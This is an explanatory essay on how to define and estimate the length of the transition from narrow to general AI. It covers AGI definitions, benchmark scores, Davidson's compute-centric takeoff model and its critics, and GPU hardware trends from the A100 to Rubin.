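# How long the transition from narrow to general AI could last, and what sets its pace

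## What lies between narrow and general AI, and when the period starts and ends

Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks, such as recognising faces or transcribing speech, and cannot apply that skill to other tasks. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people across nearly all intellectual work. The chatbots and software agents of the 2020s fit neither description, and nobody knows how long AI will stay in between. In VentureBeat in 2020, Gary Grossman, a technology executive at the communications firm Edelman, called the in-between systems "transitional AI".

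Grossman's example of narrow AI was AlphaGo, the program that beat the human world champion at the board game Go. AlphaGo cannot play any other game, however simple. A general system, as he described it, could beat the champion and then learn chess or anything else. That year OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model trained on text from the internet. With no further training, it could write stories, produce computer code, translate and do some arithmetic, and it could do things its makers had not planned. Grossman accepted the consensus that GPT-3 was not AGI, but he thought it did not fit the definition of narrow AI either.

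Grossman wrote that the transition could last "just a few years, or it could last decades". It could be short if new AI chip designs advanced quickly and if intelligence arises from complexity, so that a network becomes intelligent once it is large enough. (He had in mind a comparison by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, between the size of networks and the number of synapses in a brain.) Grossman didn't give probabilities for either outcome or a test for telling when the transition is over, and without such a test nobody can say how long it took.

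### The vocabulary

Nearly all the systems in this debate are neural networks, which do arithmetic in layers. A network first turns its input, such as a sentence or a picture, into numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called parameters, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. The results become the next layer's input. In a network for images, the early layers may pick out edges and the later ones whole digits or faces. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, which followed little over a year later, has 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many.

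Training sets a network's parameters. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is whatever comes next, so people do not have to label the data. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, which means a model in use does not learn from its conversations the way an employee learns on the job.

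Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The number of parameters and the amount of training data together determine how much compute a model's training needs (Korinek, 2024, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models, and sometimes people, can be tested on the same questions.

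Single benchmarks become less useful as models master them, and two broader measures have become common. The time horizon, which the evaluation group METR tracks, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon depends heavily on that rate. For one leading model, it is 12 hours at 50% success but only 70 minutes at 80%, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model, with GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at about 162.5. Both measures can show how fast AI is progressing, but neither defines the level at which general AI begins.

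### Choosing a start

Grossman's starting point was GPT-3. Chen and Chokshi (2020), in *16 Minutes on the News #37*, date the paper describing it to late May 2020. Counting from then, the transition had lasted about six and a half years by December 2026, already near the upper limit of what most people would call "a few years".

The period arguably started earlier. In the 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd rates systems by how many tasks they can do and how well they do each, and suggests GPT-2 as a possible example of a system that is "general and weak". If breadth alone is enough to make a system no longer narrow, the period began in early 2019 and has lasted almost eight years.

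The start of the period could also be dated later, to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2021, more than a year after GPT-3, *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of Stanford's long-running AI100 study of the field, still classed every state-of-the-art application as narrow. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the lowest level of general AI. Counted from ChatGPT's release, the period had lasted four years.

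GPT-3 looks like the best choice of these. GPT-2 could attempt many things but did few of them well enough for anyone to rely on. The 2022 date marks when the public got access to a fairly general system, but such systems had existed for two years by then. In the summer of 2020, OpenAI was giving only private access to GPT-3. The choice changes the estimated length of the transition by about four years, which matters much more if the transition is short than if it takes decades.

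### Choosing an end

The end of the period is much harder to define. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning "has slipped" since then. Most current definitions rely on a set of tests, a profile of human mental abilities, a level of performance, or paid work.

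The simplest way to define the end of the period is with a test. In the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge reads typed replies and tries to tell whether a person or a machine wrote them. Morris and colleagues reject it because language models already pass some forms of it and because in practice it tends to show how easily people are fooled. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks instead: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translate ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues reply that failing one of these tasks may show that a system is not general, but that it is unclear whether passing all five would show that it is.

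ARC-AGI-3 illustrates a different weakness, which is that a model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that feeds it the task and carries out its actions. The benchmark consists of small unfamiliar worlds without instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the goal and then plan. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). That month Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society points out that neither of them named a definition or a test.

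*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this using ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human abilities based on about a century of statistical work on test results. Each ability is worth ten points out of a hundred.

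| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled between the two models, but the more important result is that both scored zero for storing memories. The tests for this are everyday ones, such as recalling the name of someone met yesterday or repeating a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Developers work around the weakness by feeding the model a long record of past material each time they use it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one fails on tasks that need days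 or weeks of accumulated context. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 with a zero for storing memories and still be crippled by a kind of amnesia. The total gives the ten areas equal weight, a choice others might make differently. A score of 100 is also a high standard, since it requires mastery of all ten areas, which a college degree does not guarantee.

Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website in August 2026, so the 57% figure describes a model more than a year old. Todd expects newer models with good software around them to do better, especially on memory, but doubts that they would get full marks in every area. He also guesses that full marks would not be enough, because some abilities are hard to test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) supports using a list of abilities that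 nobody can quietly narrow after seeing a model's results, but criticizes the definition for leaving out autonomous action and not settling whether doing well when prompted is enough. This seems a real gap, because a system could answer every question on the list and still need a person to decide what it should do next.

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, define several levels of performance instead of a single threshold for general AI. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The higher levels are based on percentiles among adults who have the relevant skill: "Competent" is the 50th, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" is better than everyone. Both narrow and general systems can be rated at any level. AlphaGo is rated as an Exceptional narrow system, and ChatGPT, in 2023, as an Emerging general one. To be rated at a given level,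 a general system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks. It must demonstrate this performance but need not have been deployed.

The ladder does not mark any rung as the end of the transition. Its inventors think Competent AGI fits most older definitions best, while OpenAI's definition belongs near Exceptional. In 2023 they listed no system at either rung, and according to Todd, a 2025 revision still put the best models at Emerging. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also equates AGI with the Competent rung, and adds that the first such system will be superhuman at many tasks, because today's models already are.

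*Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises an objection by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the ladder classes every system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of breadth instead. Their objection is a strong one for studying the transition, which consists largely of growing breadth. The ladder is also hard to apply in practice. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on it, finds that existing tests fail to cover the full range of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with human performance. Without those comparisons, it is hard to confirm or refute a claim that a model has reached the 50th percentile on most tasks.

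OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Todd defines it more precisely as AI that can do most economically important remote work for the same cost as a skilled human, or less. The cost matters because a system that did an accountant's job for ten times an accountant's salary might pass every test of mental ability and still replace almost nobody.

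Morris and colleagues object that defining general AI by economic value implies deployment, which can stall for legal or social reasons even when the machine is capable. Hendrycks and colleagues add that money is a poor sign of generality, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They reserve the term "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

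Forecast dates for general AI can differ by decades depending on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey asked when machines would outperform people at every task and when labour would be fully automated, and the median answers were 69 years apart. Part of that gap may be sensible, because buyers will still want humans in some jobs. But a job is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beat people at every task could do nearly any job. Much of the gap probably reflects how the questions were worded, and Sarma and colleagues list it among the framing effects that weaken such surveys.

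### Why the ends can fall years apart

The choice of definition matters more because AI improves unevenly. Real models are "jagged", far above most people at some things and below almost everyone at others. A system that improved at everything at the same rate would pass the four kinds of finish line at about the same time.

By the autumn of 2026, AI was far better at some tasks than others. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. An AI system running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in its first four months, according to Huxiu. The two results are not directly comparable, because the shop opened months before Astra's release and most of its losses came under an older model.

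Trials of one model on many kinds of work are better evidence. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, describes one from November 2026 in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He sets the bar at an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for this, but the model used the code of two existing apps to work out how to control the keys, and wrote six playable games at the first attempt. When told to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment salespeople. Mollick concluded that the model "almost" met his bar. It still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks,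 and the gaps were harder to describe than before because they were no longer simple errors. This is one user's judgement, though a careful one, and his definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he admits, most actual jobs.

Earlier in the year, Todd had listed what the models of the time did worse than almost any human. They could not manage a project that ran for more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, resist someone trying to cheat them, or learn from experience beyond about a week's worth of context. Some of that list is probably out of date, but the problems with learning and memory have persisted. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive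 by 2028*. Continual learning and memory make up the ability on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

Weak memory does much more harm in a job than on a benchmark that takes an afternoon, because employees learn most of what they know about the customers and the unwritten rules over months of working there. The transition can therefore end years earlier by a definition based on tests than by one based on paid work, even if nobody's opinion of the machines changes. Someone who accepts the higher of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores as the end could say that the transition lasted a little over six years, from May 2020 to September 2026. By the standard of OpenAI's charter, it was still going on in December, and there was no agreed way to measure how much was left.

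## How the length can be calculated: a gap divided by a rate of progress

Forecasters have tried to calculate how much of the transition is left, which nobody can measure directly, by dividing a gap by a rate of progress. The gap is how much more it takes to build general AI than some weaker system, and the rate is how fast developers' capacity to build it grows. Davidson (2023) made the main attempt in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, a period that forecasters call "takeoff". His median estimate was about three years.

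A cognitive task here is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in the worker's head. A plumber's decision about how to fix a leak counts, but turning the wrench does not. Each task's weight is its share of what people earned from cognitive tasks in 2020. AI must be able to do the task "readily", meaning that organisations would profit from handing it over and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone who does the task. A task can meet these conditions even if no one has adopted AI to do it.

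Davidson admits that 20% of cognitive tasks is a fairly arbitrary point from which to measure the transition. One success, such as driverless cars, could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to workers, so AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year if everyone who could profit from it used it. It would be hard to tell when AI had reached 20%, because nobody has a good way to measure the percentage of tasks it can do.

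The three-year estimate covers only takeoff, which starts when AI can do a fifth of the world's mental work. In 2023 Davidson thought that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. In his main simulation, the median date for full automation was 2043, 23 years after GPT-3, and takeoff took up about the last three of those years. When he assumed that general AI needs about 100,000 times less compute, the median date moved to 2033 and takeoff shrank to less than two years. In both simulations, most of the transition from GPT-3 to full automation comes before takeoff.

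### The size of the gap

Davidson measures the gap in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If an improved algorithm needs one operation where the algorithms of 2020 needed ten, each of its operations counts as ten. This puts bigger computers and better algorithms on a single scale. It also requires the strong assumption that some amount of compute, however enormous, would have been enough to train general AI with the algorithms of 2020.

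His best guess for that amount is 10^36 FLOP. He estimates that a system that can do 20% of tasks would need 10^32 FLOP, so the gap between them is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. The largest training run by the middle of 2022 had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude is thin. The gap cannot be larger than the whole distance from existing systems to general AI, which was nearly 12 orders of magnitude on these figures. Davidson thought that even a run 300 times larger than those of the time would not produce a system that could do 20% of tasks, and this brings the ceiling down to about nine. Below that ceiling he had several rough comparisons to go on:

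- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. If two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, it is a factor of 90,000, or about five orders of magnitude.
- When forecasters extrapolate the scores of GPT models, the models master some language benchmarks about four orders of magnitude earlier than others. Paid work is more varied than benchmarks, so the real gap is probably larger.
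- Among people, a brain that is 10% bigger goes with about five more IQ points. Stretched very far, this means that a brain ten times bigger would add about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A network ten times bigger needs about 100 times the training compute, or two orders of magnitude.
- Some work may require training in which the model acts for weeks before anyone can tell whether it did well. If short exercises are enough for 20% of tasks but the rest need month-long ones, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.

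He also considered how awkward it is to automate part of a job. A system that can do half of an accountant's work may be of little use until someone reorganises the office around it. If that is common, AI won't readily automate 20% of tasks until it is close to automating everything, which makes the gap smaller.

Davidson concluded from this evidence that anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible. The brain comparison seems to be the weakest evidence, because it treats intelligence as a single quantity that rises evenly. No human, whatever their brain size, has abilities as uneven as those GPT-5 showed in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues.

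### The inputs that close it

The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of three numbers:

effective compute = dollars spent on the run × calculation per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

Spending on a single run can rise if the world buys more AI chips or if developers use a larger share of them for that run. Davidson guessed that worldwide spending on compute would double about every three years once investors understood what AI was worth. The share could rise much faster, but only up to a practical limit, and he expected that increase to cover about one of the four orders of magnitude.

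For chips and algorithms he used growth models from economics, which relate progress to the total research done so far. In the past, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research came with about five doublings of computation per dollar. For algorithms, it came with only about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, though the data are poor. He combined these ratios with a forecast of research budgets, and expected computation per dollar to double every three years at first and then faster, and algorithmic efficiency to double about every 2.2 years. The 2.2-year figure is deliberately cautious, since most measurements in particular fields showed efficiency doubling every one to two years.

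Together, these trends raise effective compute about fivefold a year at first and about 2.5-fold a year once the share of chips has reached its limit. The average is half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross. This calculation leaves out any help from AI itself.

### The formula and what it gives

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the calculation fits on one line:

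years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth of effective compute)

The formula follows from compound growth. After n years, effective compute has multiplied by the yearly growth factor raised to the power n. The length of the transition is the value of n at which this equals the gap, which can be found by taking logarithms in any base.

If developers use five times more compute each year and algorithms become three times more efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The base-10 logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and that of 15 is about 1.18, so crossing the 10,000-fold gap takes 4 / 1.18, or about 3.4 years. If effective compute grows only threefold a year, the logarithm is 0.48 and the answer is about 8.4 years, close to the eight years Davidson calculated assuming no help from AI.

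| Gap in effective compute | Years at 15 times a year | Years at 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| 100 million | 6.8 | 16.8 |

All three gaps are within the range that Davidson considered plausible, and the largest takes four times as long to cross as the smallest. Going from the fast rate to the slow one makes the transition only about 2.5 times as long. The gap is also harder to estimate than the rate, because there are records of how fast training runs have grown, but nobody has yet built the system at the far end of the gap.

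Because the length depends on the logarithm of the gap, a bad guess about the gap has a limited effect. If the true gap is ten times larger than someone thinks, the transition takes about ten months longer at the fast rate and two years longer at the slow one. That error is tolerable, but an error of a factor of 10,000, which the evidence does not exclude, changes the answer from a few years to most of two decades if growth is slow.

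*Takeoff speeds report*, the longer document behind Davidson's summary, works through a similar example with a millionfold gap. Spending grows at 30% a year, calculation per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. Because these rates are continuously compounded, they add up to 110%, which is a threefold increase each year. At that rate, the gap takes about 13 years to cross.

A constant rate is hardest to believe over long periods. At the fast rate, a gap of 100 million takes 6.8 years to cross, by which time developers would be using more than 50,000 times as much compute as at the start. Chips would get cheaper, but not nearly that much at the pace Davidson expected, so spending would have to rise enormously. In his simulations, he capped the cost of the largest run at about 1% of world output. Crossing the gap would therefore probably take longer than the 6.8 years in the table,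 unless something else sped up to compensate.

### The feedback from partial automation

The formula leaves out the work that AI does on the way to general AI, and that work could speed up research. Davidson built his main model, the Full Takeoff Model, largely to include it. A team at the research group Epoch AI wrote the model's code, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone change the inputs and see how the results change.

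The model runs as a loop. At each step it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and converts this into a percentage of tasks that AI can do. AI then takes over those tasks in chip research, algorithm research and the rest of the economy. As a result, chips and algorithms improve faster, and a richer economy has more to spend on the next run, which produces AI that can do more tasks. Davidson also assumed that investment would surge once AI could do about 6% of tasks, because its value would be obvious by then.

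Suppose that AI automates half the tasks in some kind of work. The people who used to do them move to the other half, which now has twice as many workers, and output doubles if AI keeps pace on its own half. AI can do far more than keep pace, since copies are cheap, but extra output on the automated half helps less and less when the human half holds everything up. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI labour would add at most another factor of four, for a total of between two and eight. In general, if AI can do a fraction x of the tasks, output rises by a factor between

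1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)³

Automating 20% of tasks speeds up research by a factor of between 1.25 and about 2, while automating 75% speeds it up by a factor of between 4 and 64. AI therefore helps modestly when takeoff begins and much more near the end, so takeoff could still end suddenly after a few years of ordinary-looking progress. These are immediate gains, and research slows again over time as it uses up the easier discoveries.

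With human effort alone, Davidson's full model gave about 12 years, longer than the simple calculation because it includes more bottlenecks. Adding automation reduced this to about five. He then ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs, and the median fell to 2.9 years. Part of the drop came from discarding combinations of inputs that implied the AI of the day would already be doing much more than it was, which lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The rest came from allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. One run in ten gave less than 0.8 years and one in ten gave more than 12.5.

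The 2.9 years is close to the 3.4 years from the one-line formula only by coincidence, and neither figure supports the other. The formula assumes rapid growth from the first day, while growth in Davidson's model starts slowly and accelerates. If effective compute were already growing 15-fold a year before AI helped much, the feedback in his model would make the period even shorter.

In Davidson's model, if the requirement for general AI stays at 10^36 FLOP, a larger gap makes takeoff longer but brings general AI sooner. The system that can do 20% of tasks then requires less compute, so it arrives earlier and starts speeding up research earlier. A short takeoff therefore doesn't imply that general AI will come soon.

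### Objections to the model

The size of the gap is a guess, as Davidson acknowledges. He ranks it as the second most important input, after the compute needed for general AI, which is also a guess. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments by an unnamed reviewer, argues that he combined his evidence wrongly. Several of his comparisons show only that the gap is at least a certain size. If one shows that it is at least two orders of magnitude and another that it is at least four, the conclusion should be "at least four", but averaging them gives three.

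The reviewer also rejects evidence from progress within a single skill, because the compute it took to get from a weak Go player to a champion is weak evidence of the distance between the easiest paid mental work and the hardest. Davidson replies that a gap much larger than five orders of magnitude would be hard to square with how much intelligence varies with brain size in people and chimpanzees. This is not very convincing, because he notes that brain comparisons ignore how uneven AI's strengths are. The reviewer seems to be right, and if so the best guess for the gap should be above 10,000.

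A deeper objection is that tasks may not be ordered by compute. The model resembles the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising flood that covers the lowlands first and the peaks last. The model works only if every task has a height, meaning the amount of effective compute at which AI can do it. For some tasks, the obstacle may be something other than compute, such as a lack of data. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* points out that the equation for effective compute has no term for data, although a model can't learn a trade from examples that nobody has recorded.

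GPT-5 reasoned about new problems far better than GPT-4 on the same tests. This counts against the review's argument that language models had shown no real ability to reason abstractly and that more compute alone would not supply it. Neither model could store memories, however, as we would expect if storing them requires a new design rather than a larger network.

Davidson lists the missing data as a limitation and says it could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers can get more. His model treats new ideas as gains in efficiency, so a large breakthrough counts as a sudden jump in effective compute. He gave about a 6% chance to a jump near human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Because of such jumps, he set his personal probability of a takeoff shorter than a year about ten percentage points higher than the simulations did. This accounts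 for breakthroughs that come early, but not for a task that no amount of compute would unlock without an idea nobody has had, because the gap for such a task can't be expressed as an amount of compute.

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* worried more about breakthroughs that come early, such as chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The reviewer would not have been shocked if some trick of this kind had taken AI "over the finish line" within a few years. The reviewer also worried that Davidson had understated the value of better designs by treating them as a fixed multiplier, and cited a comparison of the transformer, the network design behind GPT, with an older design. The transformer's advantage grew as both got more compute. Between the training runs of the early 2020s and one of 10^36 FLOP, that growth would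 be worth an extra factor of about 150. A single change of design is a weak basis for a forecast, but if the pattern held, it would shorten the transition.

Compute spent after training complicates the scale further. A model that produces 100 solutions to a problem and picks the best can do as well as a much larger model that produces one. Davidson thought this could reduce the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, or more. The reviewer thought the case for including this effect was so strong that Davidson's model should include it by default.

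The last group of objections concerns the growth models, which economists fitted to periods when people did nearly all the research, but which Davidson applies to a period when machines do most of it. The reviewer compares this to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer also asks for tests. One would be to start the model in 2012 and check how well it predicts the next ten years. Another would be to find its earliest surprising prediction, perhaps for about 2027, and wait to see whether it comes true.

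How much AI labour speeds up research is especially uncertain. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* argues for a much heavier penalty for this, which moves full automation in the best-guess scenario from 2040 to 2045. A reader commented on the review that the penalty should not apply to an AI assistant that doubles each researcher's speed, because this is different from adding a second researcher. That seems correct for assistants, but less clearly so for millions of AI systems that work on their own.

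Later growth models have not settled the matter. Ryan Greenblatt reviewed GATE, a newer model from Epoch AI, and wrote that it was unclear how the model handled the hardest questions, such as how fast returns to algorithm research fall as algorithms approach their limits. He thought its assumptions amounted to ignoring AI that is better or faster than people.

Davidson does not claim much precision. He calls one of his figures for bottlenecks a "wild guess", and after adjusting for what the model omits, he gives a one-in-ten chance that takeoff would last less than four months and the same chance that it would last more than 20 years. The obvious alternative is to extend past trends in a straight line, but that assumes research effort will keep growing at its old pace, which is unlikely if AI starts to do the research. Davidson's model is more useful for seeing which assumptions produce a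 short or a long takeoff than for its three-year estimate.

### Two other ways to define speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the speed of progress as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how difficult further improvement is. If both double, the pace stays the same. In Davidson's model, research budgets and AI labour supply something close to optimisation power, and the 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research are roughly an inverse measure of recalcitrance. Bostrom's ratio explains why progress might speed up, but it has no units and so cannot give a number of years. It also applies to a later period because, as Davidson notes,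 Bostrom's takeoff runs from human-level AI to superintelligence, so it starts where the transition ends.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The speed depends on how sharply the doubling time falls from one doubling to the next. *Takeoff speeds report* gives an imaginary series of doubling times, 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, which shrink by factors of 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a factor of 4 or more fast and a factor of 2 or less slow.

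By this measure even the industrial revolution was fairly gradual. According to the historical estimates in *Takeoff speeds report*, the doubling time fell from 539 years for the doubling that ended in 1500 to 33 years for the one that ended in 1913, and no doubling was more than 2.7 times as fast as the one before it. Davidson expected a couple of doublings during the move to general AI to be 3 or 4 times as fast as the one before.

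Christiano's definition has the advantage that statisticians already measure output, while nobody measures the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI can do. But output can lag far behind AI's abilities. For example, a hundred billion artificial architects would not lead to many more houses without more bricks and machinery.

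## What better AI chips contribute

Grossman's first condition for a short transition was fast progress in AI chip design. In 2020 he worried that neural networks were about to run short of computing power and electricity, which could bring another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and investment like those of the 1980s and 1990s. He wrote in VentureBeat that he hoped the dozens of companies then designing AI processors would strip out the circuits that AI does not need. Chips have improved quickly since then, but better chips alone would take two to three decades to close a 10,000-fold gap. Most of the growth in compute since 2020 has come from buying more chips.

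### What makes a chip faster

Nearly all the computing time in a neural network goes to multiplying grids of numbers, called matrices. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip can do thousands of them at once. The graphics processing unit (GPU), which companies like Nvidia first developed for video games, has thousands of small cores working in parallel, so it is much better suited to multiplying matrices than an ordinary processor is.

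Smaller transistors let designers fit more cores into the same area, and each transistor uses less energy when it switches. Nvidia's A100 GPU of 2020 had 54 billion transistors. Its Rubin GPU of 2026 has 336 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Smaller transistors explain only part of that increase. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs had already almost reached the largest area that chip-printing machines can expose at once. Since 2024 Nvidia has therefore joined two pieces of silicon and sold them as one GPU. The second piece makes each GPU faster but uses more silicon, so speed per dollar is a better measure of progress than speed per chip.

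Specialised circuits have made a larger difference. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, each of which did 64 of each per tick by multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers and adding a third. Nvidia has also removed circuits, leaving its newest GPUs with few of the 64-bit units that physicists and engineers need for precise simulations. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that performance in that format has fallen since 2022. This is the kind of specialisation Grossman hoped for, although much of it came from Nvidia, which already dominated the market.

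Chips also run faster when they use fewer bits, the zeros and ones that make up each number. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, because circuits for shorter numbers are smaller and there is less data to move. Shorter numbers are also less precise, since a 16-bit format can represent 65,536 different values and a 4-bit format only 16. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, developers have learned to work with less precision, and the usual formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. There is little or no room to go lower, so this source of progress has nearly run out.

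Faster arithmetic doesn't help a chip that is waiting for data. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters fills 70 gigabytes of memory, and a conventional language model has to read nearly all of it to produce each word or part of a word. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can read the whole model at most 48 times a second. Rubin could do so about 270 times a second. One reading can serve many users at once, but memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the chip, still limits how fast and cheaply a model can answer. Between 2007 and 2025, the bandwidth of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled only about every 3.4 years, while their 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.4 years.

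The last factor is the links between chips. No single GPU can train a leading model, so developers divide the work among many thousands, which must exchange results before starting the next step. A slow connection leaves all of them idle. Nvidia links 72 Rubin GPUs in one rack so closely that they behave like a single processor, and ordinary network equipment connects the racks.

### From the A100 to Rubin

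The table gives each GPU's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, in petaFLOP/s (10^15 operations per second). The speeds, bandwidths and power figures are Nvidia's specifications, except for Rubin's power of roughly 1.8 kilowatts, which comes from *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* by Tom's Hardware. The last column comes from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers used, so that a chip does not score higher merely for using shorter numbers.

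| GPU | Year | 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | Power (kilowatts) | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 3.35 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 2.5 | 8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 2.5 | 8 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4.0 | 19.2 | 1.8 | no estimate |

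Rubin is about 13 times as fast as the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, a gain of roughly 50% a year over six years. It also draws 4.5 times as much power, so its speed per watt is less than three times the A100's, a gain of about 19% a year.

Nvidia's headline figures are much higher. At the January 2026 launch, the company promised 50 petaFLOP/s per GPU, five times as much as Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. That figure is for running a model in 4-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia labels it "sparse", meaning it depends on the chip skipping zeros in the data. For training, without skipping zeros, Nvidia lists 35 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits, 17.5 at 8 bits and 4 at 16 bits. A developer who can train entirely in 4-bit numbers therefore gets almost nine times the speed of one who needs 16-bit numbers. Nvidia has also lowered its memory bandwidth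 figure, from 22 terabytes a second in the January announcement to 19.2 on its current page.

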